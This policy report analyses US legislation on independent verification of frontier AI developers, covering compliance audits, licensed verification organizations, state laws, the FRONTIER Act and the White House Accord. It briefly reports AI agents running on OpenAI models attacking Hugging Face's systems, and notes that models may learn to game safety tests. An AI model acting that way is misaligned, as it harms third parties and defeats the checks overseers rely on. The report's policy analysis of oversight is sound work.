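# Writing third-party verification of AI developers into law: the political, legal and constitutional questions

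## What third-party verification is and why it might need a statute

In third-party verification, an outside body, or verifier, checks an AI developer's claims about the safety of its models, or what the developer does to keep them safe. The verifier can be a research nonprofit, a consultancy or an audit firm. Such a check could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise than an internal review, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's overview, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). In the United States, these checks still depend mostly on the developer's consent. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists one state, Illinois, that requires yearly audits of large developers, and those start only in 2028.

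Only a few companies are frontier developers, which train the general-purpose AI models that require the most computing power. Two of them are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Each statute sets its own thresholds for which companies count as frontier developers. Legislators single these companies out because of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass death, serious injury or very large property damage. For instance, a model might help someone build a biological weapon, or AI agents might attack computer systems on their own.

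Leading developers publish a frontier AI framework, a written plan for finding and reducing such risks. Anthropic's plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, commits the company to add safeguards as its models reach specified thresholds of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. But each developer writes its own plan, runs the tests, reads the results and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Kalkar and colleagues point out that developers also largely control who does any outside testing, who pays for it and what the public gets to read.

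More disclosure would be only a partial solution. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many of the relevant details are properly confidential and take an expert to interpret. They add that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given the results in other industries. They propose something like a financial audit, in which an independent expert reads the confidential material and publishes a conclusion that others can rely on.

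### Compliance and adequacy

A verifier can address two questions that are often confused. A compliance audit checks whether the developer did what its framework or the law requires. An adequacy assessment judges whether the framework and safeguards would reduce risk enough if the developer followed them. For example, if a company promises to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, a compliance auditor looks for records of the tests, while an adequacy assessor judges whether the tests would catch a dangerous model.

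The answers can differ in practice. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that covered, among other things, the danger from AI systems that carry out AI research. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, examined that part at Anthropic's invitation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The level of risk therefore looked acceptable, but the company may not have applied its own rule correctly. The reverse case is more worrying, because a developer that promises very little can keep every promise and pass a compliance audit while the risk is high.

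The public presumably wants to know whether a company's practices are adequate, which is much harder to establish than compliance. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make structured, standardized claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Nor does anyone have a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Good scores on existing tests may mean only that training taught the model to game them. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors verify the company's claims and then compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. That is broader than a pure compliance audit, but industry best practice is still a comparison with other companies, so it would not reveal a shortfall that the whole industry shares.

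### From regulatory markets to the IVO

If judging adequacy takes rare expertise, a government agency may not have enough of it. In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" to address this problem. The government would set the outcome it wants, such as a ceiling on some kind of harm, license private bodies to secure that outcome, and require AI companies to hire one of them. The licensed bodies would choose their own methods and compete to find better ones, under government supervision. Hadfield and Clark wanted to avoid both detailed rules from legislators who lack the technical knowledge and self-regulation, which leaves the industry unaccountable to the public.

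Competition can reward lenient regulators, because companies have a reason to pick them. The scheme therefore depends on how well the government supervises the private bodies. Anthropic acknowledged this problem in its proposals for a federal law, which The Decoder described in 2026. The proposals include a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, to prevent "evaluator shopping".

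Fathom, a nonprofit funded by philanthropists and not by corporations, put the same division of labor into draft legislation. It calls the private body an independent verification organization (IVO), meaning a verifier that a government has licensed or designated under a statute. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model in which government sets outcome-based safety standards, licensed expert bodies compete to verify whether AI systems meet them, and companies opt in.

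The opt-in departs from Hadfield and Clark, who would have made the purchase compulsory, and relies on a reward instead. Axios' *Bill spotlight*, written in 2025 while Fathom was looking for sponsors in state legislatures, describes the exchange. A company shows an IVO that it meets a heightened standard of care in some area, such as children's safety, and in return gets protection from some legal risk. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who became a fellow at Fathom, helped come up with the idea. The label has since spread to schemes without that bargain, such as the FRONTIER AI Act, pending in Congress, which would require developers to use a licensed verifier.

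### Verification by consent in 2026

Meanwhile, AI developers have increasingly invited outsiders to check their work, and these reviewers can publish unfavorable findings. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its models that provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and framing.

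What the reviewer gets to see, and when, is harder to settle. In the summer of 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated with Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. The Reuters story *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, published in The Indian Express, reports that the inquiry at OpenAI was planned for two days but took six, over three visits. The researchers received the fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had flagged gaps in the data. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but said that the risk of deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Reviewers face this pressure even without a contract clause, because they depend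 on developers to invite them back.

In September 2026 both companies promised something more permanent. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to "embedded evaluators", outside teams with ongoing access comparable to an employee's. They are to verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether models and the training process are aligned, meaning that the models behave as their developers intend. Amodei pointed to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. Much of this is compliance work. Amodei says, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, that the evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to.

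Outlook India reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would adopt the idea too. Later that month the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary pledges that President Trump has called "morally binding". The pledges include independent evaluation, but the accord contains nothing on how the evaluations should work.

That left the terms to private negotiation. Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture, although a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded teams should have no other significant business with the lab they assess. On October 5, according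 to The Indian Express's sources, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By October 8 Anthropic had apparently softened its position in some of the talks. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

A week later, in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. The team has six members, with office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture stay off limits. Anthropic withholds the architecture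 for fear of leaks, since evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it generally tries to share even this when the stakes justify it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrowly scoped investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
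| 2 | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may publicly challenge the redactions |
| 3 | Comparable to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

METR is in the third tier and SecureBio is in the first. SecureBio is a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report.

A developer's right to redact can remove much of the value of a verifier's right to publish. From August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic could not block that conclusion, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses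 that the company redacted a majority of the evidence the researchers had found most informative.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. McCandlish also stressed that the study was separate from the embedded-evaluator program. The concern about helping others go faster is serious, but the cuts leave the public relying on METR's word, and the company under review decides how much of the evidence to release.

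OpenAI's arrangements were less advanced. In October it said it was still finalizing contracts with outside assessors. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC story, OpenAI had also just dismissed three employees, two of whom believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive company information.

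### What only a statute can add

Independent evaluation today relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies, as Kalkar and colleagues put it. Most basically, a statute can require developers to submit to verification. Voluntary verification covers only the companies that agree to it, and developers are less likely to agree if they have more to hide. A company that does volunteer takes on burdens that its rivals can avoid, which may be part of why Amodei asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies. By November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) had included auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

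A statute can also give evaluators a right of access. If a developer refuses to give transcripts to an evaluator working under contract, the evaluator can complain publicly or quit, but will still not have the transcripts. Legislators could specify which records a developer must hand over, set a deadline and name someone to settle disputes.

Verifiers themselves may need legal protection. At least one existing contract, which Reuters has seen, bars the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. A statute could override such terms for defined kinds of findings. It could also forbid retaliation against verifiers and the employees who talk to them, a protection that evaluators asked for in a public letter with more than 200 signatures. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices.

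Finally, a contract binds only the parties to it. METR's doubts about Anthropic's early-warning threshold did not by themselves oblige Anthropic to act, and a favorable review would not have given the company a defense it could rely on in court. Legislation is needed to attach a penalty or a liability shield to a verifier's finding, or to give an official the power to act on it.

Even so, a statute is not obviously a good idea. Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature while the science of measuring loss of control is so young. A law that demands a verdict on adequacy too early could produce confident reports based on little evidence. Kalkar and colleagues warn that a mandate without sound institutional design leaves oversight open to capture by the industry. Laws are also slow, which is why Amodei wants companies to set voluntary standards in parallel. These objections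 apply to some provisions more than others. A legally binding judgment that a model is safe enough requires a mature science of AI risk, while a duty to open the records or a ban on retaliation does not.

Whoever drafts such a law has to answer these questions:

- Which developers must submit to verification?
- Must the verifier decide whether the developer kept its promises, or whether the remaining risk is acceptable?
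- Who may act as a verifier, who chooses it, who pays it, and who checks its work?
- What may the verifier see, and what may the developer hold back?
- What must the public be told, and who decides on redactions?
- Does a good report protect the developer in court, and does a bad one count against it?
- Who can act when a verifier finds a serious failure, and how fast?
- How much of that power may a private body hold?
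- May each state set its own rules, or should Congress set one rule for the whole country?

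## The laws passed so far and the bills pending

In 2026, four states passed measures on outside verification of AI. Virginia ordered a study, and Connecticut and California set up voluntary schemes for developers. Only Illinois requires large developers to hire an outside verifier, who must audit their compliance every year. Nobody has yet enacted the strongest design, a compulsory adequacy assessment, which is the core of the FRONTIER Act now before Congress. The largest developers have also made promises to the White House that fall due at least a year before any audit these laws require.

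| Measure | What it provides | Status in early December 2026 | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia HB 797 / SB 384 | A legislative commission studies IVOs | Signed in April 2026 | Possible licensing bill in early 2027 |
| Connecticut HB 5222, section 47 | Voluntary pilot with up to five IVOs | Passed in May 2026, after SB 5, a signed law with similar language | Evaluation of the pilot |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | State designation of IVOs and a registry of AI auditors; SB 813 obliges no developer to hire an IVO | Both signed on September 9, 2026 | SB 813 criteria due by January 1, 2028 |
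| Minnesota SF 4636 / HF 4544 | Licenses for IVOs; voluntary for developers | Introduced in early 2026 | New bill needed in 2027 |
| Ohio HB 628 | Licenses for IVOs | Introduced in the House | Session ends with the year |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compulsory yearly compliance audit | Signed in 2026 | Audits start in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Compulsory adequacy assessment of the largest developers, plus compliance audits | In House committee | Lapses on January 3, 2027 |
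| White House Accord | Voluntary pledges, including outside auditors | Signed on September 29, 2026 | Auditors by December 31, 2026; standards by January 31, 2027 |

### Virginia's study

Virginia became the first state to legislate on independent verification organizations (IVOs) in April 2026, when Governor Abigail Spanberger signed companion bills HB 797 and SB 384. They direct the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to evaluate a framework for IVOs. The legislation passed 84–14 in the House of Delegates and 40–0 in the Senate, according to Fathom (2026), which promotes the IVO model.

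The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes a more specific assignment, in which the commission must recommend legislation to license AI auditors under a new or existing state agency. The coalition expects legislators to be considering a bill in early 2027. It is an advocacy group whose staff advised lawmakers on several of these measures, so its forecast may be optimistic.

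For now, the Virginia law gives verifiers no official standing and imposes no new duties on developers. The lopsided votes are weak evidence of how a licensing bill would fare, because a study requires nothing of developers and doesn't commit legislators to further action. The study could still be useful if the commission finds out how many organizations can do the work, since a licensing law would accomplish little without qualified applicants.

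### Voluntary verification in Connecticut and California

In May 2026, Connecticut's General Assembly passed HB 5222. Section 47 has the Department of Consumer Protection run a multi-year pilot, in which it may approve up to five IVOs. Fathom says the pilot follows the organization's own opt-in model, and that a company whose product passes gets a seal of approval and some evidentiary benefit if it is sued. A policy institute at the University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent and whether to establish reciprocity with other states.

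The votes cited in Fathom's announcement, 32–4 in the Senate and 131–17 in the House, were for SB 5, an earlier bill that included similar language. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5 even though a technology trade group had asked for a veto. The idea of a pilot therefore had broad support in Connecticut, and SB 5 appears to give it some basis in law.

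Because the pilot is voluntary, the university's evaluators will have difficulty telling whether verification reduces harm. Companies that already take safety seriously are the most likely to sign up, so their products might cause less harm than others even without verification. The pilot is also not specific to catastrophic risk. The maker of a children's chatbot could presumably take part as readily as a frontier developer, and the state would learn little from the chatbot about how to verify safeguards against biological weapons.

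California's SB 813 is more elaborate than the Connecticut pilot but requires no more of developers. The enacted text (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) defines an IVO as an AI auditor that the state's Government Operations Agency has designated. To be designated, an auditor must have demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so.

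By January 1, 2028, the agency has to write the rules for this designation:

- **Applications.** An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies and methods it proposes to use.
- **Criteria.** The agency must at least consider whether the applicant can assess risk, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses.
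- **Suspension and termination.** The procedures must take account of, among other things, misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity.

The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the legislature. These groups have a lot to do because AI has only one generally recognized risk management framework, according to the Transparency Coalition. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory, released it in 2023. Compliance is voluntary, and an update is under way. California is in effect asking its agency to help identify the standards it will use to choose the verifiers.

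SB 813's 2028 deadline applies only to the rules, and the bill sets no date by which the agency must designate an IVO. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, funding and governance, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. If the agency takes until the deadline to finish the rules, the first reports will arrive in 2029 at the earliest.

Even then, SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating AI in California. It gives IVOs no right to see a developer's records. Designating an IVO is also not a state endorsement of any AI model.

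SB 813 was more ambitious when Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in February 2025. The attorney general was to designate private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers a presumption of reasonable care in court, as the earlier digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. A Senate committee held the bill back that May. Later versions dropped the presumption and proposed a new state commission to designate IVOs. The final amendments gave that job to an existing agency instead.

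Press accounts of the votes differ, so the legislative record is the safer guide. According to LegiScan's *Independent verification organizations* (2026), which reproduces that record, the Senate passed the bill 31–7 on January 27, 2026, and the Assembly passed an amended version 67–6 on August 30. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the same day with nobody opposed and 39 senators in favor according to the roll call, or 37 according to the bill's history. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, and it became chapter 179 of the 2026 statutes. The bill had lost the proposed commission by the August vote, which may partly explain why no senators opposed it then after seven had in January, although the roll calls alone don't show the senators' reasons.

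On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1405, which CIO Dive describes as a state registry for AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Registration is a basic requirement for people who want to work as auditors, while designation under SB 813 is for those with proven expertise in risk.

*California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, contains the bill's text as of March 2026, before its final passage, and shows roughly how the registry would work. Under that version, an auditor would have to enroll with the Government Operations Agency before its first covered audit, pay a fee and describe its procedures in enough detail for an outsider to judge them. The agency would publish this information and set up a website where anyone could report misconduct. Auditors would have to keep their documentation for ten years. They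 could not have a financial interest in a company they audit beyond the audit fee, work for it in the 12 months before or after an audit, or retaliate against employees who reported violations to the state.

That version covered only audits that a state statute required. The registry would then have had little effect on frontier developers, since California does not require regular audits of them. The Transparency Coalition describes the enacted law as much broader, barring anyone from offering or conducting an AI audit without registering. If so, a nonprofit such as Berkeley-based METR might have to register before carrying out even an audit that the developer had requested. That would give California some control over voluntary verification, which no other state has.

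Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the California laws were a first step toward a more complex system in which more audits are required or expected. That seems fair, since California has begun to organize a supply of verifiers but some other law will have to create demand for them.

### Licensing bills in Minnesota and Ohio

Minnesota's SF 4636, with its House companion HF 4544, is the clearest example of a scheme that is voluntary for developers but still difficult for verifiers. Under *SF 4636* (Minnesota Legislature, 2026), an organization seeking a license would submit a plan to the state's commissioner of commerce. For each risk the organization proposed to verify, the plan would have to specify an acceptable level, measurable indicators, targets for those indicators and what developers must do to meet the targets.

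The commissioner could grant a license only if the applicant had shown its independence and every element of the plan was adequate to keep the risk at an acceptable level. If the plan was adequate for only some risks, the license would cover only those. A developer could then ask the IVO to verify a model, or a company that deploys AI could ask it to verify an application. The IVO would keep monitoring and would have to withdraw the verification if the company stopped cooperating or failed to correct a problem. A company that passed would get a presumption against liability for the kinds of harm the verification covered.

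This is a voluntary adequacy assessment. The private body proposes how much risk is acceptable, and the commissioner accepts or rejects the proposal. If an IVO later revised its requirements, the new ones would take effect as soon as it notified the commissioner, who would then have six months to reject them. An IVO that wanted to attract more clients could therefore loosen its requirements and verify models under the looser ones before the state objected. If the commissioner rejected the changes, the IVO would have 30 days to fix its plan and work out which models it needed to reassess.

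The bill is much stricter about failure. The commissioner would have to revoke an IVO's license if a verified model caused material harm of the type the IVO was supposed to prevent. The commissioner could let the IVO fix the problem first, but the bill contains no exception for an IVO that had done careful work. This rule would give verifiers a strong reason to be careful, but it might also put off good applicants, who would risk their license every time they approved a model.

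Ohio's HB 628 would also create a license for IVOs that verify the reduction of AI risks. The Ohio General Assembly's *License artificial intelligence risk mitigation organizations* lists introduction in the House as the only completed step. The Transparency Coalition's October account of enacted measures mentions neither state, but it also omits Connecticut.

The Ohio bill will expire unless it passes by the end of the year, when the state's two-year session ends. Minnesota's regular session ended in May, and its bills do not carry over to the legislature that meets in January 2027. Both texts are still worth reading because sponsors often reintroduce failed bills with few changes, and legislators elsewhere can borrow from them.

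### The compulsory audit in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. The Transparency Coalition calls the audit the foundation of the act, because the other duties give the auditor something to check.

A developer must first write and publish a frontier AI framework and update it every year. The framework must cover how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, protects its systems against intrusion and governs itself internally. Before deploying a new or modified frontier model, the developer must publish a transparency report. It must also provide summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. The act also provides for an auditor and sets rules on what the auditor may see, how long the audit results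 must be kept and what the public can read.

The act's main advance over voluntary verification is that a developer cannot decline to be verified. It also cannot avoid scrutiny by having no framework. The act prescribes subjects that the framework must address, such as cybersecurity, which narrows the loophole that lets a company that promises little pass easily.

Illinois requires verification only of compliance, which is easier to judge than adequacy. A developer could probably still set itself weak standards, though, and the public may take a clean audit as a sign that the model is safe.

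There is a good argument for starting there. Auditors know how to compare conduct with a written rule, and courts know how to review such a comparison. A year of preparation also gives developers time to set up records and auditors time to hire. But models are changing so quickly that the systems the first auditors examine in 2028 may have little in common with those legislators had in mind in 2026.

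The Illinois audits begin in 2028, the same year California's criteria for IVOs are due, so a developer that has to choose an auditor early that year may have only new criteria to go by, or none. SB 813 directs the California agency, as far as practicable, to align its criteria with existing audit standards and to accept work done for substantially similar requirements. If the agency follows this direction closely, California's list of designated verifiers could become a guide for developers that need an auditor in Illinois, even though neither state's law depends on the other's.

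### The FRONTIER Act

Of these measures, only the FRONTIER Act would require any developer to undergo an adequacy assessment. It sorts developers into three tiers by computing power, revenue and spending on AI, and each tier takes on the duties of the one below. All frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new model and notify the government of serious safety incidents. Large frontier developers would also have to register, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. Very large ones would also have to retain a licensed IVO to continually assess whether their framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the detailed rules and license the IVOs. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce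 issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a dangerous model, and would displace some state laws, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan.

The largest companies would face both a compliance audit and an adequacy assessment. Requiring both makes sense, because even an adequate framework doesn't protect anyone if the company doesn't follow it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the Under Secretary 180 days from enactment to issue the rules for frameworks and for licensing IVOs. Large developers have a year from enactment to hire their first compliance auditor. They have longer to hire an IVO, until one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that has room for a client. Companies that enter a tier later get 90 days, if that gives them more time.

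If the President signed the bill on March 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due by August 28, and the first compliance audits would have to be under contract by March 1, 2028. If the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO at the end of 2027, the largest developers would have until the end of 2028 to retain one. Since an IVO must report at least every six months, its first report might not come until the middle of 2029.

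The bill sets no deadline for the first license. Companies cannot hire an IVO before one exists, so it is reasonable for the duty to undergo an adequacy assessment to begin only after one is licensed. But if no applicant met the standard, the duty would never begin. An Under Secretary who disliked the program could also delay it by being slow to approve applicants. A drafter could reduce this risk by setting a deadline for the Under Secretary to either license an IVO or explain to Congress why no applicant qualified.

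Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, after splitting up a much longer discussion draft. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. The House referred the bill to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and, for the parts in its jurisdiction, to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. LegiScan's September record shows no later action.

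Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, one of the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). He also wanted new language on containing AI systems, after agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. By mid-September, Obernolte was instead hoping for a hearing in November. The bill might then be combined with others from the original draft for a full House vote in December, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The Science Committee had approved its share of those other bills in July, but none had reached the House floor, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

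On November 19 Trahan released an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast notes that she did not release the full text, so the July bill is still the only complete version in public. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting. Developers would have to disclose recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build its own successors with few people involved, and submit to audits of it. Obernolte, the bill's other author, had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead alone.

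As of early December, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law, and states were acting without one (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The FRONTIER Act is very unlikely to become law before the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The House and Senate would have to pass identical versions and the President would have to sign the bill, all within a month, and its authors disagree over the text.

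Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so a member would have to reintroduce H.R. 9925 in the 120th Congress. The new bill would get its own number and committee referral, and its sponsor would have to gather cosponsors again. No hearing or committee vote on H.R. 9925 would count toward the new bill. The wording could also change from the July version, and Trahan's outline suggests that it will.

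Democrats won majorities of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues, so in the new Congress they will take over the committees that decide which AI bills get a hearing. But under current Senate rules, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A verification law will probably still need some Republican votes, or at least President Trump's consent.

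### The White House Accord

The executive branch can act faster because it doesn't need a vote in Congress. On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a page of voluntary pledges that left open how independent evaluation would work. Deadlines followed in December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

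If the companies keep to these dates, each will have an outside auditor at least a year before the Illinois audits start. The accord also covers several of the most important developers at once, whereas a state has to consider the limits of its jurisdiction. Early audits could also help legislators, California's working groups and a future Under Secretary by showing which records auditors need, how long the work takes and where companies resist.

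However, the companies have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor might therefore sign a contract without knowing what it will have to check, and the company will choose its auditor before anyone has settled what a good audit requires. A company could add the standards to the contract later, but it would be negotiating with an auditor that already depends on it for fees.

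The standards are described as covering internal controls, the procedures a company uses to make sure its staff follow its policies, such as requiring a senior manager's approval before a release. An auditor can check that the approval took place without judging whether the model was safe to release. Unless the standards go further than their description suggests, the accord's auditors will do something closer to a compliance audit than an adequacy assessment.

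The accord is voluntary, so it does not bind developers that stay out, and a signatory that misses the December deadline faces no fine. But under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer that failed to retain an IVO would risk a civil penalty of up to $1 million per day. The accord also cannot displace the Illinois act, so companies covered by the act will have to meet its requirements regardless of what they have promised the President.

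Other laws might give the pledges a little force. If a company falsely told the public that it had an independent auditor, a consumer protection agency could treat the statement as deceptive, and investors in a listed company might sue. But these laws would not stop a company from openly withdrawing its pledge. The accord could also lapse if this administration lost interest or the next one dropped it, while a statute stays in force until the legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down.

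## Which developers are covered and what the verifier must decide

Ideally, a statute would require verification of the companies with the most dangerous models. But nobody can tell how dangerous a model is before examining it, so legislators rely on criteria that are easier to measure. The FRONTIER Act uses three: the computing power that went into a model, the developer's revenue and its spending on AI.

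### Computing power, revenue and spending

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, meaning individual calculations such as a multiplication. The count includes the original training run and any later training that substantially modifies the model. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train such a model. Its finances over the preceding 36 months then determine whether it belongs in a higher tier:

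| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | None |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Compliance audit and continual adequacy assessment |

A developer enters an upper tier only if it meets both financial conditions. The figures include the developer's affiliates, and spending counts regardless of how the company accounts for it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, estimates that the top tier contains about five companies.

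California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, uses the same computing threshold but has no spending test. Most of its duties apply only to companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). The discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act also set a $500 million revenue threshold, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports. The Canary Institute objected that a well-funded lab with no revenue could train frontier models without having any duties under the draft.

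The July bill partly fixes this. It has no revenue minimum for the lowest tier, and it adds the spending test to the other two. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, argues that tying coverage to large investments in research spares smaller companies unnecessary red tape (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

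### Two developers the thresholds would miss

Suppose a company has spent $12 billion of investors' money on AI in three years and trained a model above the computing threshold, but has not sold anything. Its spending exceeds the $10 billion minimum for the very large tier. But because it has no revenue, it isn't even a large frontier developer, so it needs no framework, compliance auditor or IVO.

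The company would still have to report serious safety incidents to the government and publish a report on each new model it deployed. But the bill defines deployment as making a model available to third parties, so a company that used its models only internally would have no such reports to publish. If the company's revenue later reached $60 million, it would need a compliance audit, but it would not need an adequacy assessment until its revenue passed $5 billion.

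Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, would close this gap by requiring either the revenue or the spending rather than both. That would work, but it would also put a bank with $6 billion in revenue in the top tier if it trained one frontier model cheaply. A test based on spending alone would be better targeted. Revenue is some indication of whether a company can afford a verifier, but so is having $10 billion to spend on AI.

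The second gap is that a dangerous model may not exceed the bill's compute threshold if it is trained efficiently enough. Suppose a model that could help build a biological weapon takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train this year, and better methods halve the requirement every year. Next year a developer could train an equally dangerous model with exactly 10²⁶ operations, which equals the threshold but does not exceed it, and the year after with half that. A developer with no larger models would have no duties under the bill, not even to report incidents. The Secretary of Commerce could not issue an emergency order against the model either, unless the developer had derived it from a model already under such an order. Even a very large developer could leave the efficient model out of its framework, which has to cover only frontier models.

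Training compute is also becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can get better results by letting a model use more computing power when it answers a question. The FRONTIER Act does not count that computing power. Brundage and colleagues add that a model trained on specialized data may be dangerous in one field despite poor general abilities. A model trained only on biological data would probably fall outside the bill, however much computing power its training took, because the bill covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general use.

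### Thresholds that can only rise

The bill lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons.

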